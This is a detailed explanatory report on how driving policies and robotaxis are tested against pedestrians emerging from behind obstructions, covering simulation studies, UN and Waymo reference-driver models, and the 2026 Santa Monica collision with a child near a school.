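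To measure anticipation, a tester would have to let the car choose its speed and record how fast it was going at the exposure. Running the same street without the dummy would show whether the car slows for places where a child could hide or only for a dummy it has already seen. Timing the dummy is the hard part, because the tester can't know in advance when the car will arrive. Schnelle and colleagues suggest releasing the dummy according to the car's own planning software, which would make the runs easier to repeat. But the tester would need the manufacturer's cooperation for this, and also for the map. They point out that someone could tamper with a test by changing the map, and that even a map made in good faith could make the result unrepresentative if it was made specially for the track.

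## How do current driving policies respond to hidden pedestrians?

In simulations published in 2026, many driving policies kept their normal speed past places where a pedestrian could be hiding, then hit the pedestrian who came out. Policies that slowed down beforehand hit far fewer pedestrians but travelled much less distance. Retraining made learned policies safer, mostly by making them approach more slowly, and to a lesser extent by improving their braking once someone was in view. These are all research systems, so the results don't directly describe the software in commercial robotaxis.

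### Controlling when the pedestrian appears

The most detailed results come from *OnCue*, a study whose program adds hidden road users to recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of short drives on real streets. The original recordings contain almost no suitable emergencies. When the researchers replayed 33,648 of them with a simulated car, they found only three in which a hidden road user would have hit the car, and in all three the car had at least four seconds to react.

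The program inserts a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle and controls the exposure and the contact. It measures both against a reference car that follows the recorded route and reacts to the recorded traffic but not to the inserted road user.

Suppose the reference car reaches the chosen point of contact 5 seconds into the recording. The pedestrian has to come into view at 3.5 seconds for a reaction window of 1.5 seconds, or at 4.5 seconds for a window of 0.5 seconds. The place and time of contact stay the same.

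Getting the window right isn't enough. If both events happen a second late, the window is still 1.5 seconds, but a recorded van that was supposed to hide the pedestrian may have driven on. The program fixes both times by working backwards from the point of contact:

1. It finds the first point on the pedestrian's route that the reference car could see at the exposure time.
2. It places the pedestrian out of sight, at a start from which they can pass through both points on time.
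3. A learned model of how road users move proposes 64 paths.
4. The program rejects any path on which the pedestrian would come into view too early, move faster than a person can, or miss the requested window by more than 0.2 seconds.

In 96.6% of the pedestrian tests that passed these checks, both events occurred within 0.2 seconds of the requested times. In a smaller comparison, leaving out the two timed points lowered that share from 96.8% to 66.3%.

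The program calculates what the car can see by drawing straight lines from a sensor 2.3 metres above the road. It treats ground well away from roads, crossings and recorded road users as opaque, so an empty lawn can block the view just as a hedge would.

### Reactive and Anticipatory tests

*OnCue* checks whether the car could still have avoided a collision after the exposure by searching 1,316 manoeuvres without using the planner under test. Each manoeuvre combines a speed plan, such as braking at up to 8.3 m/s², with a steering plan, such as keeping to the lane, swerving and returning, or changing lanes.

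The search tries manoeuvres from two moments in the reference car's approach. One is the exposure. The other is the earlier moment at which the pedestrian would have become visible if the obstruction were transparent. To save time, it starts with 288 of the manoeuvres and goes on to the rest only if none of those is safe after the exposure. Each test then gets a label:

- **Reactive:** at least one manoeuvre that begins at the exposure avoids a collision.
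- **Anticipatory:** no manoeuvre that begins at the exposure does, but at least one that begins at the earlier moment does.
- **Unresolved:** no manoeuvre works from either moment.

For a car that can only brake, the worst-timed child in the worked example would be an Anticipatory test at 108 km/h and a Reactive test at 60 km/h. The boundary between the two is higher than the 33 km/h calculated earlier because the search starts each manoeuvre the moment the pedestrian becomes visible, with no response delay. Even when the researchers delayed the manoeuvres by half a second, 81.9% of the Reactive pedestrian tests still had a safe manoeuvre.

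The search also lets the car leave its lane, so some Reactive tests would be Anticipatory for a lane-confined car.

Whether a test is labeled Anticipatory depends heavily on how fast the reference car approaches, not only on the street and the pedestrian. When the tests were generated again with a reference car whose target speed was 20% lower, only 53.7% of the Anticipatory pedestrian tests kept their label, and nearly all the others became Reactive. In almost half of these tests, then, a modest reduction in speed let the car avoid the pedestrian after the pedestrian came into view.

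### Results when only early caution helps

Five planners drove 61 Anticipatory pedestrian tests. Three were versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead. The basic version responds only to visible traffic, the slower version has a lower target speed everywhere, and the occlusion-aware version slows for hypothetical road users hidden near parked vehicles. PDM-Closed simulates several possible paths and picks the one with the best score. LatentDriver learned to drive from recorded data.

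The table also shows the results of 216 Reactive pedestrian tests. The percentages are weighted to represent the larger set of tests the samples came from. The last column shows the median distance each planner covered in four seconds with no pedestrian present.

| Planner | Collisions, Anticipatory | Same tests, transparent obstruction | Collisions, Reactive | Distance in 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
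| Basic rule-based | 100% | 7.2% | 6.5% | 40.9 m |
| Slower rule-based | 11.6% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 23.9 m |
| Occlusion-aware rule-based | 23.7% | 7.2% | 0.4% | 17.1 m |
| PDM-Closed | 83.8% | 53.5% | 26.0% | 41.1 m |
| LatentDriver | 73.9% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 45.6 m |

The 100% in the first row follows almost by definition, because the basic planner drives much like the reference car until the exposure, and a test counts as Anticipatory only if the search found no way for the reference car to avoid the collision from that point. The 7.2% is more informative because the basic planner had the same rules and brakes but could see through the obstruction. It then avoided nearly all of these collisions, which suggests that it had lacked early warning.

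The slower planner had no such warning and still hit only 11.6% of the pedestrians. It averaged about 22 km/h, compared with 37 km/h for the basic planner, so it covered 42% less distance. A test that also penalised over-caution would lower its score.

Timing also explains some of the slower planner's success. Most of the pedestrians moved on a fixed timetable, so a slow car could arrive after they had gone. In 16 tests where the pedestrian began by standing still, the researchers also ran a version in which the program held the pedestrian back until the car approached. The slower planner hit nobody on the fixed timetable, but hit two of the 16 pedestrians (12.5%) when they were held back. For this reason, *OnCue* also counts safe responses, which exclude runs in which the car reached the scene late. By that stricter measure, the slower planner succeeded in only 6.1% of tests. However, the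 measure also counts a car as late if it slowed down for a good reason.

The occlusion-aware planner collided twice as often as the slower planner and travelled a shorter distance. This is only weak evidence against slowing selectively, because the planner used a simple set of imaginary hazards and there were only 61 tests. In the tests with hidden vehicles, the occlusion-aware planner travelled 49 metres, compared with 37 for the slower planner, but still collided slightly more often.

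PDM-Closed hit the pedestrian in more than half of the Anticipatory tests even when it could see through the obstruction, and in a quarter of the Reactive tests, where a safe manoeuvre was still available after the exposure. To find failures caused by occlusion, the researchers took 515 tests of PDM-Closed with all kinds of road user and kept those in which it had a collision when the obstruction was opaque but not when it was transparent. This left 56 tests. In 35 of them, the search had found a safe manoeuvre after the exposure, so a better response could still have prevented the collision despite the obstruction.

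### Why LatentDriver collided more when it had more time

LatentDriver did equally badly whether or not it could see through the obstruction. The researchers think this is because its input covers only an 80 by 20 metre area around the car, which can leave out road users in plain view of the sensor. Other learned planners can lose road users once they are hidden. In an example from *BeyondSight* (Papais, 2026), a planner called SparseDrive dropped a road user from its representation of the scene once another vehicle hid it completely, then planned a path through the place where that road user was heading.

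To see what extra time was worth, the researchers generated the same situations with reaction windows of one, two and three seconds. The recorded traffic and the point of contact stayed the same. Extra time helped two of the planners a great deal, but LatentDriver did worse:

| Planner | Pedestrians, 1 s | Pedestrians, 3 s | Cyclists, 1 s | Cyclists, 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule-based | 42% | 0% | 52% | 9% |
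| PDM-Closed | 67% | 18% | 59% | 6% |
| LatentDriver | 89% | 95% | 66% | 82% |

The increase for pedestrians amounts to only three more collisions in 44 situations. The one for cyclists is much firmer, with 162 situations.

LatentDriver drives faster than the reference car, which probably explains part of the result. In 29 cyclist situations, it avoided the collision with a one-second window but not with a three-second one. In the one-second versions, it was typically about a second ahead of the reference car when the cyclist appeared, so it could get past first.

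A longer window makes that harder because the cyclist has to move more slowly. Suppose the point of contact is in the middle of the car's path, and the cyclist comes into view 3 metres from it. With a one-second window, the cyclist rides at 3 m/s and is still 3 metres away if the car arrives a second early. With a three-second window, the cyclist rides at 1 m/s and is one metre away, at the edge of the car's path, if the car arrives a second early.

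In the cyclist tests, LatentDriver also braked hard (at 3 m/s² or more) less often when it had more time, in 13.3% of runs with the three-second window compared with 25.9% with the one-second window. Runs with hard braking almost never ended in a collision, while about 90% of the others did. A tester using only one-second windows would have counted those 29 early arrivals as successes, although the car may not have responded to the cyclist at all.

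### Retraining LatentDriver

The search produces a safe manoeuvre for every Reactive or Anticipatory test, and a learned planner can use these as examples to copy. The researchers retrained LatentDriver on equal parts of such examples and ordinary recorded driving. For comparison, they trained another version for the same number of steps on recorded driving alone. They then ran both versions, and the original, on 484 new Reactive tests with pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles:

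| | Original | Recorded driving only | With safe examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the hidden road user | 73.3% | 78.4% | 23.7% |
| Safe responses | 8.1% | 6.5% | 37.8% |
| Car late, or road user never set off | 0.2% | 11.1% | 28.6% |
| Distance in 8 s with nobody hidden | 103 m | 71 m | 58 m |

The safe examples cut collisions by more than two thirds, but runs without a collision often didn't count as safe responses. This was mainly because the car hesitated and either arrived late or never got close enough to trigger a waiting pedestrian.

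Lower speed accounts for much, but not all, of the retrained version's improvement. When the researchers slowed the comparison version until it covered the same distance as the retrained one, its collision rate fell to about 47%, a drop 57% as large as the retrained version's. The rest of the improvement must come from something else, such as better-timed braking.

The choice of examples also affected how much the car hesitated. In some examples, the car responded early, as if it could see the pedestrian through the obstruction. With only the examples that began when the pedestrian came into view, the car covered 65 metres instead of 58 and responded safely in 41.9% of tests, while its collision rate rose only to 26.9%.

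The main limit of the method is that recorded traffic follows its original path even if the test car brakes in front of it. The researchers also tried the planners in 148 recorded encounters without inserting anyone. The car and the other road user touched in 3.4% of these encounters when the planners were trained on recorded driving alone, and in 23.4% after retraining with the safe examples. In most of these contacts, a vehicle ran into the back of the test car. When the researchers let following vehicles brake, the 23.4% fell to between 4% and 6%, depending on how quickly those vehicles reacted. Most of the increase therefore occurred because the simulated traffic couldn't react, but a car that stops without visible cause is also a hazard on a real road.

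In 124 of the 644 tests in the full set, inserted road users passed through recorded ones, but leaving those tests out didn't reduce the benefit of retraining. The tests are also limited because they bypassed perception by giving the planners the exact position of every visible object.

### Models that drive from camera images

Luo and colleagues tested and retrained three models that do their own perception. AutoVLA and ReCogDrive are vision-language-action models, which produce a path for the car from camera images and a written instruction. LAW predicts how the scene will develop but has no language component.

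The tests used real streets, rebuilt in three dimensions from recorded drives, with a parked vehicle added and a pedestrian who walks out from behind it. One pedestrian in five was a child. Each test also had a version without the pedestrian, and the rule-based driver described earlier demonstrated to the models how to drive in both. The images in the two versions are identical until the pedestrian comes into view, so the models had to learn to slow down in both but stop only when the pedestrian appeared.

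The reaction windows ranged from 1.1 to 2.0 seconds. With a half-second delay and a one-metre gap in front of the pedestrian, a car at the rule-based driver's 4 m/s needs a deceleration of

a = 8/(4T − 3)

where T is the window in seconds. This is the stopping-distance formula again, and it gives 5.7 m/s² for the shortest window and 1.6 m/s² for the longest. A car that had slowed as the rule-based driver did could therefore always stop.

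Luo and colleagues retrained the model in rounds. After each round, they divided the tests into four ranges of reaction window and calculated the model's failure rate in each. They gave ranges with higher failure rates a larger share of the next round's new training scenes. This helped somewhat. With the same amount of training, 75.1% of ReCogDrive's plans were collision-free, compared with 69.1% when every range got an equal share.

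These are the results after five rounds, on streets that the models had not seen in training:

| Model | Plans without a collision | Slows before the exposure | Brakes more once the pedestrian appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26.1% → 57.9% | 10.0% → 57.5% | 9.0% → 11.5% |
| ReCogDrive | 39.0% → 76.5% | 29.7% → 63.1% | 4.5% → 18.5% |
| LAW | 96.7% → 79.1% | 100% → 87.2% | 3.5% → 55.0% |

Before retraining, LAW barely moved, which is the only reason it looked best. In the runs without a pedestrian, it planned to cover 11% of the distance that the rule-based driver did. Retraining raised that to 87% but led to some collisions.

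The other two models learned to approach more slowly but not to react much better. The last column is a strict measure because it uses only the first camera frame in which the pedestrian is visible. In later recordings from a real van, Luo and colleagues also counted the frames that followed. By that measure, ReCogDrive showed a braking response about half the time, but no more often after retraining than before.

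Training on paired runs, with and without a pedestrian, was essential. When Luo and colleagues left out the runs without a pedestrian, ReCogDrive learned to brake whether or not anyone came out. Its share of collision-free plans rose to 94.4%, but it responded even less to the pedestrian's appearance, and in runs without a pedestrian, its progress fell from 67% to 22% of the rule-based driver's distance.

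These figures all come from plans made at fixed points along the rule-based driver's route. The results were different in closed-loop tests, where each model drove the car itself. AutoVLA's collision rate more than doubled after the first kind of retraining, from 35.6% to 74.9%. Luo and colleagues then let the models drive in the simulator during training and had the rule-based driver supply the right path from wherever each model ended up. This lowered the collision rate to 12.3% for AutoVLA and from 9.8% to 4.9% for ReCogDrive. The simulator released the pedestrian when the car reached a set position, so, as with any distance trigger, a slower car also faced an easier test.

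ReCogDrive also drove a full-size van in an empty car park, where a child dummy was pulled out on a rope from behind a parked vehicle. The safety driver had to brake in four of five runs with the original model but in only one of five after the first kind of retraining. The retrained model was doing 10 km/h when the dummy appeared, compared with 14 km/h for the original, but it never came to a complete stop.

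The version that did best in the simulator succeeded in only two of five runs. With so few runs, none of these differences is reliable. If the original and the best retrained version were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this large in the retrained version's favour about one time in ten.

The van's computer took about 0.8 seconds to produce each plan. In that time the van travels 3 metres at 14 km/h, which is tolerable in a car park, but it would travel 22 metres at 100 km/h.

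### Pedestrians in plain view

Policies also have trouble with visible pedestrians who move unexpectedly. *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) inserted pedestrians into 88 reconstructed street scenes, using movements modelled on real conflicts in traffic videos. The average driving score of seven camera-based models fell from 88.8 to 47.4.

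Training methods may contribute to this. In self-play, a policy learns by driving among many copies of itself, with no human examples. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a self-play policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and tested it in 64 situations at pedestrian crossings. When the pedestrian was waiting at the kerb, the car stopped in 39% of cases. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14%, passed behind the pedestrian in 71%, and passed in front in 15%.

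Passing behind works as long as the pedestrian keeps walking. In training, the pedestrians followed fixed paths whatever the car did, so the policy got little practice with people who stop or turn back. It also couldn't learn caution near hiding places, because the simulation had no occlusion. In separate tests in the CARLA simulator, the better of the study's two policies hit only one pedestrian, who had appeared on the road just in front of the car. This was a clear case of sudden entry, but one collision isn't enough to estimate how often the policy would fail.

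Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, trained the pedestrians as well as the car. Each pedestrian learned when to go and when to wait, and had a tendency to jaywalk that the car couldn't observe. Jaywalkers made 13% of the crossings but were involved in 62% of the collisions, so jaywalking was about eleven times as likely to end in a collision as crossing at a marked place. The car averaged 29 km/h within 3 metres of a jaywalker, almost its top speed of 30 km/h, but had slowed to 20 km/h near people at marked crossings.

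On average, the car began to brake 3.4 seconds after a jaywalker stepped into the road, which is longer than the longest reaction window in *OnCue*'s timed tests. Some of those pedestrians were presumably still far away, so the delay isn't purely reaction time.

Training the car and the pedestrians together lowered the collision rate from 20% to 14%, but the car's driving accounts for only part of the drop. When Aryan and colleagues tested the jointly trained pedestrians with the original car, the rate fell to 16%, because these pedestrians had learned to wait when a car was approaching fast. A child who runs out from behind a hedge may not have seen the car, and so may not wait. With pedestrians who never wait, the jointly trained car still collided in 16% of runs.

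## How is it decided whether the car should have avoided the collision?

Engineers and regulators usually decide this by comparing the car with a reference driver, which is a model of an attentive, careful human in the same situation. If the reference driver would have avoided the collision, the collision counts against the car. UN Regulation 157 contains two such models, and Waymo has built its own. All three are used to assess the response to a danger, but they provide little guidance on how fast the car should have been going beforehand. This limitation became important in January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica.

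### The model drivers in UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157 forbids a lane-keeping system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Annex 3 of the United Nations text gives guidance on which collisions are preventable. An assessor simulates a competent and careful human driver in one of three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped vehicle, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the system must avoid it too.

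The annex offers two models of this human. Model 1 can only brake. When another vehicle cuts in, it responds like this:

1. The other vehicle's centre moves more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, which is farther than vehicles normally wander.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge that this is a risk.
3. The driver takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s².

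Model 2 adjusts its braking to the gap. When travelling at 60 km/h towards a stationary vehicle, it needs 47 metres to stop if it brakes at a comfortable 4 m/s² after its reaction time, and 36 metres if it brakes at its maximum of 6 m/s². If the gap is between those distances, it brakes at between 4 and 6 m/s². If the gap is somewhat longer, it brakes more gently.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
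| Time to judge the risk | 0.4 s | No separate step |
| Further time before braking starts | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Further time to full braking | 0.6 s | About 0.5 s |
| Hardest braking | 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

The annex describes Model 2 as a driver who can "anticipate the risk of a collision", but the risk has to come from something visible. If the vehicle ahead is hiding a stopped one, Model 2 can't react until the vehicle ahead starts to leave the lane. Neither model slows down in case an obstruction is hiding something.

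The annex doesn't apply either model to pedestrians. In the worked example, the worst-timed child reaches the car's path 1.07 seconds after coming into view. If Model 1 were applied to this case, the car would take 1.15 seconds to start braking, so it would hit the child without slowing, whether it was travelling at 20 km/h or 108 km/h. An assessor who relied on the model would call the collision unpreventable at both speeds, although a car with a half-second delay could have stopped from 33 km/h.

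Regulation 157 treats the human driver as a minimum. According to the annex, automated systems should prevent some collisions that its model drivers can't, and the regulation requires a system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. Even so, a car passes this test, however fast it was going, if no response after the exposure could have prevented the collision.

The UN's new rules for fully automated driving also measure a system against a competent human driver. To apply that standard to a child hidden from view, somebody still has to decide what speed the competent driver would have chosen.

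### Waymo's driver who always watches the road

Waymo's best-documented reference driver is NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) points out that nobody drives like this, because all drivers sometimes look away from the road. Waymo simulated real fatal crashes with NIEON in place of the driver who had to respond to somebody else's mistake, and this reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

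NIEON doesn't have a fixed reaction time. Waymo fitted a straight line to the responses of human drivers who were watching the road when a conflict began:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event to its end. It is shorter when a child runs out from behind a van than when a car drifts out of its lane, so NIEON responds faster to the child. Lowering the intercept makes the model respond faster in every situation, as if it represented a quicker human. Waymo uses a lower intercept for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles, which makes the comparison stricter when the car encounters the most vulnerable road users.

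Waymo then runs the model with braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and counts only the best result. A human driver has to choose one without knowing the outcome, so this method also makes NIEON hard to beat.

Before Waymo began driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, it compared its software with NIEON in more than 13,000 simulated scenarios. About 48% involved a pedestrian or cyclist. In some, pedestrians came out from behind double-parked vehicles, and in one, a pedestrian jumped from the back of a delivery truck. Many of the simulations used sensor data Waymo had recorded on test tracks, so they tested perception as well as the driving policy.

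The software had to do at least as well as NIEON on both the number of collisions and the number of serious-injury events. A collision with an adult pedestrian counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated probability of a serious injury is at least 10%. For a child the threshold is 1.5%, because a car is more likely to strike a child with the lower part of its front. Waymo applied both measures to 35 groups of similar scenarios, then to all vehicles combined and to all pedestrians and cyclists combined.

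The software met the standard, but it isn't clear by how much, because Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, don't report how many collisions the software or NIEON had. The comparison uses group totals, so the car can do worse than NIEON in a particular scenario and still pass.

For sudden-entry tests, the choice of scenarios is a bigger limitation. Waymo saw little point in adding many scenarios in which NIEON couldn't avoid the collision, since the car and NIEON would both collide and the comparison would show nothing. But those scenarios include the cases that *OnCue* labels Anticipatory, where only earlier caution helps. If the comparison begins at the exposure, such a collision can never count against the car.

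NIEON's behaviour also depends on how the car drives before the emergency. In one group of scenarios with crossing pedestrians, a new version of Waymo's software had more collisions than the old one. The old version braked lightly and passed close by the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. The difference in braking also changed when NIEON began to take evasive action, and the new version had only one more collision than NIEON. This suggests that NIEON takes over from the car's own approach to the pedestrian instead of making a separate one.

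In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, ReD ("Reference Driver"), which it now uses to assess its cars. Four people from Waymo and three from Delft University of Technology developed it in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). According to Engadget's *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*, ReD simulates how a careful driver revises beliefs as a situation develops and deals with uncertainty about what other people intend.

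ReD uses active inference, the same theory as Chen and colleagues' planner, which slowed down before a hidden pedestrian appeared. A reference driver based on this theory could therefore, in principle, be used to judge approach speed. But Schumann and colleagues describe collision avoidance as detecting a threat quickly and then making the right evasive manoeuvre, which does not cover a driver's speed before there is any threat to detect.

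### The collision in Santa Monica

The most detailed official account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, a Waymo car, now empty, had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of an elementary school. It turned left and drove north. Five vehicles in the oncoming lane were queuing for the stop sign.

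A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue by its right rear door. She went round the front of the vehicle and crossed the road quickly, passing behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked, but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

NHTSA's first summary described the SUV as double-parked, but in the NTSB's account, which draws on video from the school and the car, it was waiting in a queue. The girl came from the car's left and had crossed most of its width when it hit her near the right headlight, so she might have made it across if the car had arrived slightly later.

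Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car slowed to under 6 mph before it hit the pedestrian, and that, according to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo doesn't name the model, but it was probably NIEON, because the paper on ReD came out five months later.

The difference matters for the child, because Monfort and Mueller estimate that even an adult hit at 14 mph has close to a 10% risk of serious injury. If Waymo's figures are right, the car's quick braking may have prevented a much worse injury.

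Wessling (2026), in *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child*, noted that the 14 mph figure was hard to verify because Waymo had released no video. Using NIEON also takes some judgement, as Kusano and colleagues acknowledge. In this case, someone had to decide whether the surprising event began when the girl first came into view past the Suburban or a moment later, when it was clear that she wouldn't stop.

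### What a lower speed would have changed

The calculations below are illustrations, not findings by investigators. If the Waymo braked at a constant 8 m/s² after the half-second delay used in the worked example, it would have travelled 3.8 metres during the delay and another 3.2 metres while slowing from 17 to 6 mph. The girl would therefore have been about 7 metres ahead when she came into view.

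From 15 mph, the same car would travel 3.4 metres during the delay and 2.8 metres while braking, so it would stop after 6.2 metres, about 80 centimetres short of her. It would stop short of her whatever the exact delay and braking rate, as long as both are the same at either speed, because a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph in a given distance can stop from 15 mph in a shorter one.

The calculation also keeps the car in the same place when the girl appears, but a car that had driven more slowly since the turn would probably have been farther back, with more room to stop.

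Under the same assumptions, Waymo's comparison depends on a small difference in when braking starts. A human who hit the girl at 14 mph would have braked over only the last 1.2 metres, compared with 3.2 metres for the car. At 17 mph, a car covers that two-metre difference in about a quarter of a second. Waymo is therefore claiming, in effect, that its car started braking about a quarter of a second before an attentive human would have. If the human had braked a tenth of a second sooner, the impact speed would have been under 12 mph.

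A quarter of a second is a plausible advantage for a computer that never looks away. But a slightly lower approach speed would have been worth more:

| Speed when the girl appears | Car that brakes after 0.5 s | Human who brakes after 0.76 s |
|---|---|---|
| 13 mph | Stops 1.9 m short | Stops 0.4 m short |
| 15 mph | Stops 0.8 m short | Hits her at 9 mph |
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
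| 25 mph | Hits her at 23 mph | Hits her at 25 mph |

An attentive human driver approaching at 13 mph would have avoided the girl despite reacting more slowly. Waymo's model human probably starts at the car's own speed of 17 mph, in which case the comparison doesn't include such a driver.

Both UN models would have set an even lower standard for the car. At 17 mph, the reaction window in this example is 0.92 seconds. Model 1 wouldn't have started braking by then, and Model 2 would barely have begun, so both would have hit the girl at about 17 mph. Waymo's model driver sets the strictest standard of the three, but that standard still covers only the reaction.

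### Was 17 mph too fast?

The speed limit doesn't clearly show whether the car should have avoided the collision. The NTSB places the collision in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The car was 8 mph below the limit where it hit the girl, but 2 mph above the limit that had applied a moment earlier.

Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car had probably been speeding just before the collision. That is possible but not certain. In the illustration, the girl came into view when the car was about 5 metres past the end of the 15 mph zone. The car had recently turned out of a junction and may still have been accelerating. Going from 15 to 17 mph over that distance takes a gentle 1.2 m/s², so the car could have obeyed both limits, though it broke the 15 mph limit if it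 had been holding a steady 17 mph.

A car can also obey the speed limit and still drive too fast for the conditions. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice opening the federal safety regulator's investigation, the agency is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the drop-off hour and the children nearby. It is also examining how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it keeps to posted limits, and what the car did after the impact. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports that Waymo was already under federal investigation in Austin, where its cars had driven past school buses picking up or dropping off students.

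Waymo's statement about the collision gives the car's speed but not the reason for it, and doesn't mention the school, so it doesn't show whether the car was being cautious enough. In earlier work, however, the company's researchers answered the general criticism that the reference driver leaves out approach speed. Kusano and colleagues limit their comparison to conflicts that other people start, and present it as one of several methods that Waymo uses before it puts software on the road. Another method replays recorded drives with the new software, and these include ordinary driving as well as emergencies. On this view, the criticism is unfair because other tests are supposed to cover approach speed.

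Waymo also has some evidence that its cars slow down in advance. In the track tests by Schnelle and colleagues, the car slowed for parked vehicles so often that the testers had trouble creating an emergency. The 17 mph speed in Santa Monica may likewise have been deliberate, since the limit was 25, or the car may not have reached its intended speed after the turn. The published facts fit both explanations, which have very different implications for how careful the driving policy is.

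Other defenders compare the car with the people who actually drive past schools. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, William Riggs, who directs a research initiative on autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, said that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many humans in a school zone, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed. The illustration supports his second point, since a human driving at the legal 25 mph would not have started braking before hitting the girl.

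A reference driver is supposed to be careful, not typical. Waymo already applies this standard to attention: its NIEON model assumes a driver who never looks at a phone, though many real drivers do. It would be consistent to apply the same standard to speed and ask how fast a careful driver would pass a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time. That is harder to model than a reaction time, but researchers could record drivers' speeds at similar places and choose a cautious one, as Waymo does when it sets a stricter response time for pedestrians. They would still have to decide how cautious that speed should be.

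Neither federal investigation appears to have reached a conclusion. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause by September 2026, and it intends to issue safety recommendations. NHTSA's case began as a preliminary evaluation, and its questions, which Waymo reproduces in its reply, cover much more than the car's reaction. NHTSA asked how Waymo maps school zones and determines their speed limits, and how its cars recognise children and groups of children. It also asked for video from at least the last 30 seconds before the impact, and for the car's speed, acceleration and planned path. Those records should show whether the car was still accelerating out of the 15 mph zone when the girl appeared, and what speed it was planning to reach.

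## What does a passed test show about a driving policy?

A pass shows that the car avoided a collision in one situation, at the speed it was travelling, but not that the policy drove sensibly. A policy that crawls along every road will pass most tests with hidden pedestrians. A policy whose developers tuned it to the published test will also pass most of them, until the tester changes the dummy's speed or aim point, as Euro NCAP's new variations do. And a policy can pass every test on a list and still crash often if the list leaves out situations that are common on the road.

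### Measuring over-caution

The simplest way to detect a policy that is slow everywhere is to remove the hazard and see how far the car gets. *OnCue* used this test and found that retraining had slowed LatentDriver. But progress alone doesn't show whether a car's caution is useful.

A tester has to record speed beside hiding places separately from speed on open road, because two cars with the same average speed can differ in whether they can stop for a child who runs out. Suppose one car drives at a steady 40 km/h, and another drives at 50 km/h but slows to 33 km/h beside hedges. If hedges line 485 metres of each kilometre, both cars take 90 seconds per kilometre, ignoring the time the second car spends braking and accelerating. The second car can always stop for the running child in the worked example, but the steady car may hit that child at 17 km/h.

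Another way is to grade each response. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-part assessment that outside testers can run without access to the car's software. One part is a competency test, which the paper compares to a human driving test. The other, the Driving Intelligence Test, has the car drive whole laps in simulated traffic. *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) gives more detailed results.

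The competency test covers 14 situations, with difficulty based on human driving. For vehicles that cut in, the researchers took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and calculated how hard a car would have to brake for each combination of gap and speed difference. A case is medium-risk if between 1% and 10% of the recorded drivers braked that hard, and high-risk if fewer than 1% did. The test leaves out trivial cases and those that require harder braking than any of the drivers managed. The car attempts each case three times and fails the situation if it collides even once.

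The researchers also grade the car's behaviour as aggressive, assertive, normal, conservative or ultra-conservative. When a pedestrian uses a crosswalk, they measure how close the car comes before the pedestrian has crossed. Between 3 and 8 metres is normal, and more than 8 is conservative. They also measure how long the car waits before entering the space the pedestrian has just left. Less than a second is aggressive, and several seconds is conservative.

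### What the grades revealed about Autoware

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, in a simulator that gave it the exact position of every object. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 situations. The table merges the two cautious grades into one and the two bold grades into another. Unless otherwise noted, the grades for moving road users describe the car's behaviour before the conflict ended.

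| Situation | Collided | Too cautious | Normal | Too bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle cuts in | 0% | 81% | 2% | 17% |
| Vehicle in the next lane drifts over | 0% | 34% | 0% | 66% |
| Stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane | 0% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Pedestrian on a crosswalk | 0% | 38% | 61% | 1% |
| Same, after the pedestrian has crossed | 0% | 71% | 25% | 5% |
| Pedestrian crosses elsewhere | 79% | 0% | 0% | 21% |

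Autoware passed the first five rows, but the passes do not show how differently it behaved. It overreacted to most vehicles that cut in. When a vehicle drifted over from the next lane, Autoware was too bold in two thirds of runs and merely avoided contact.

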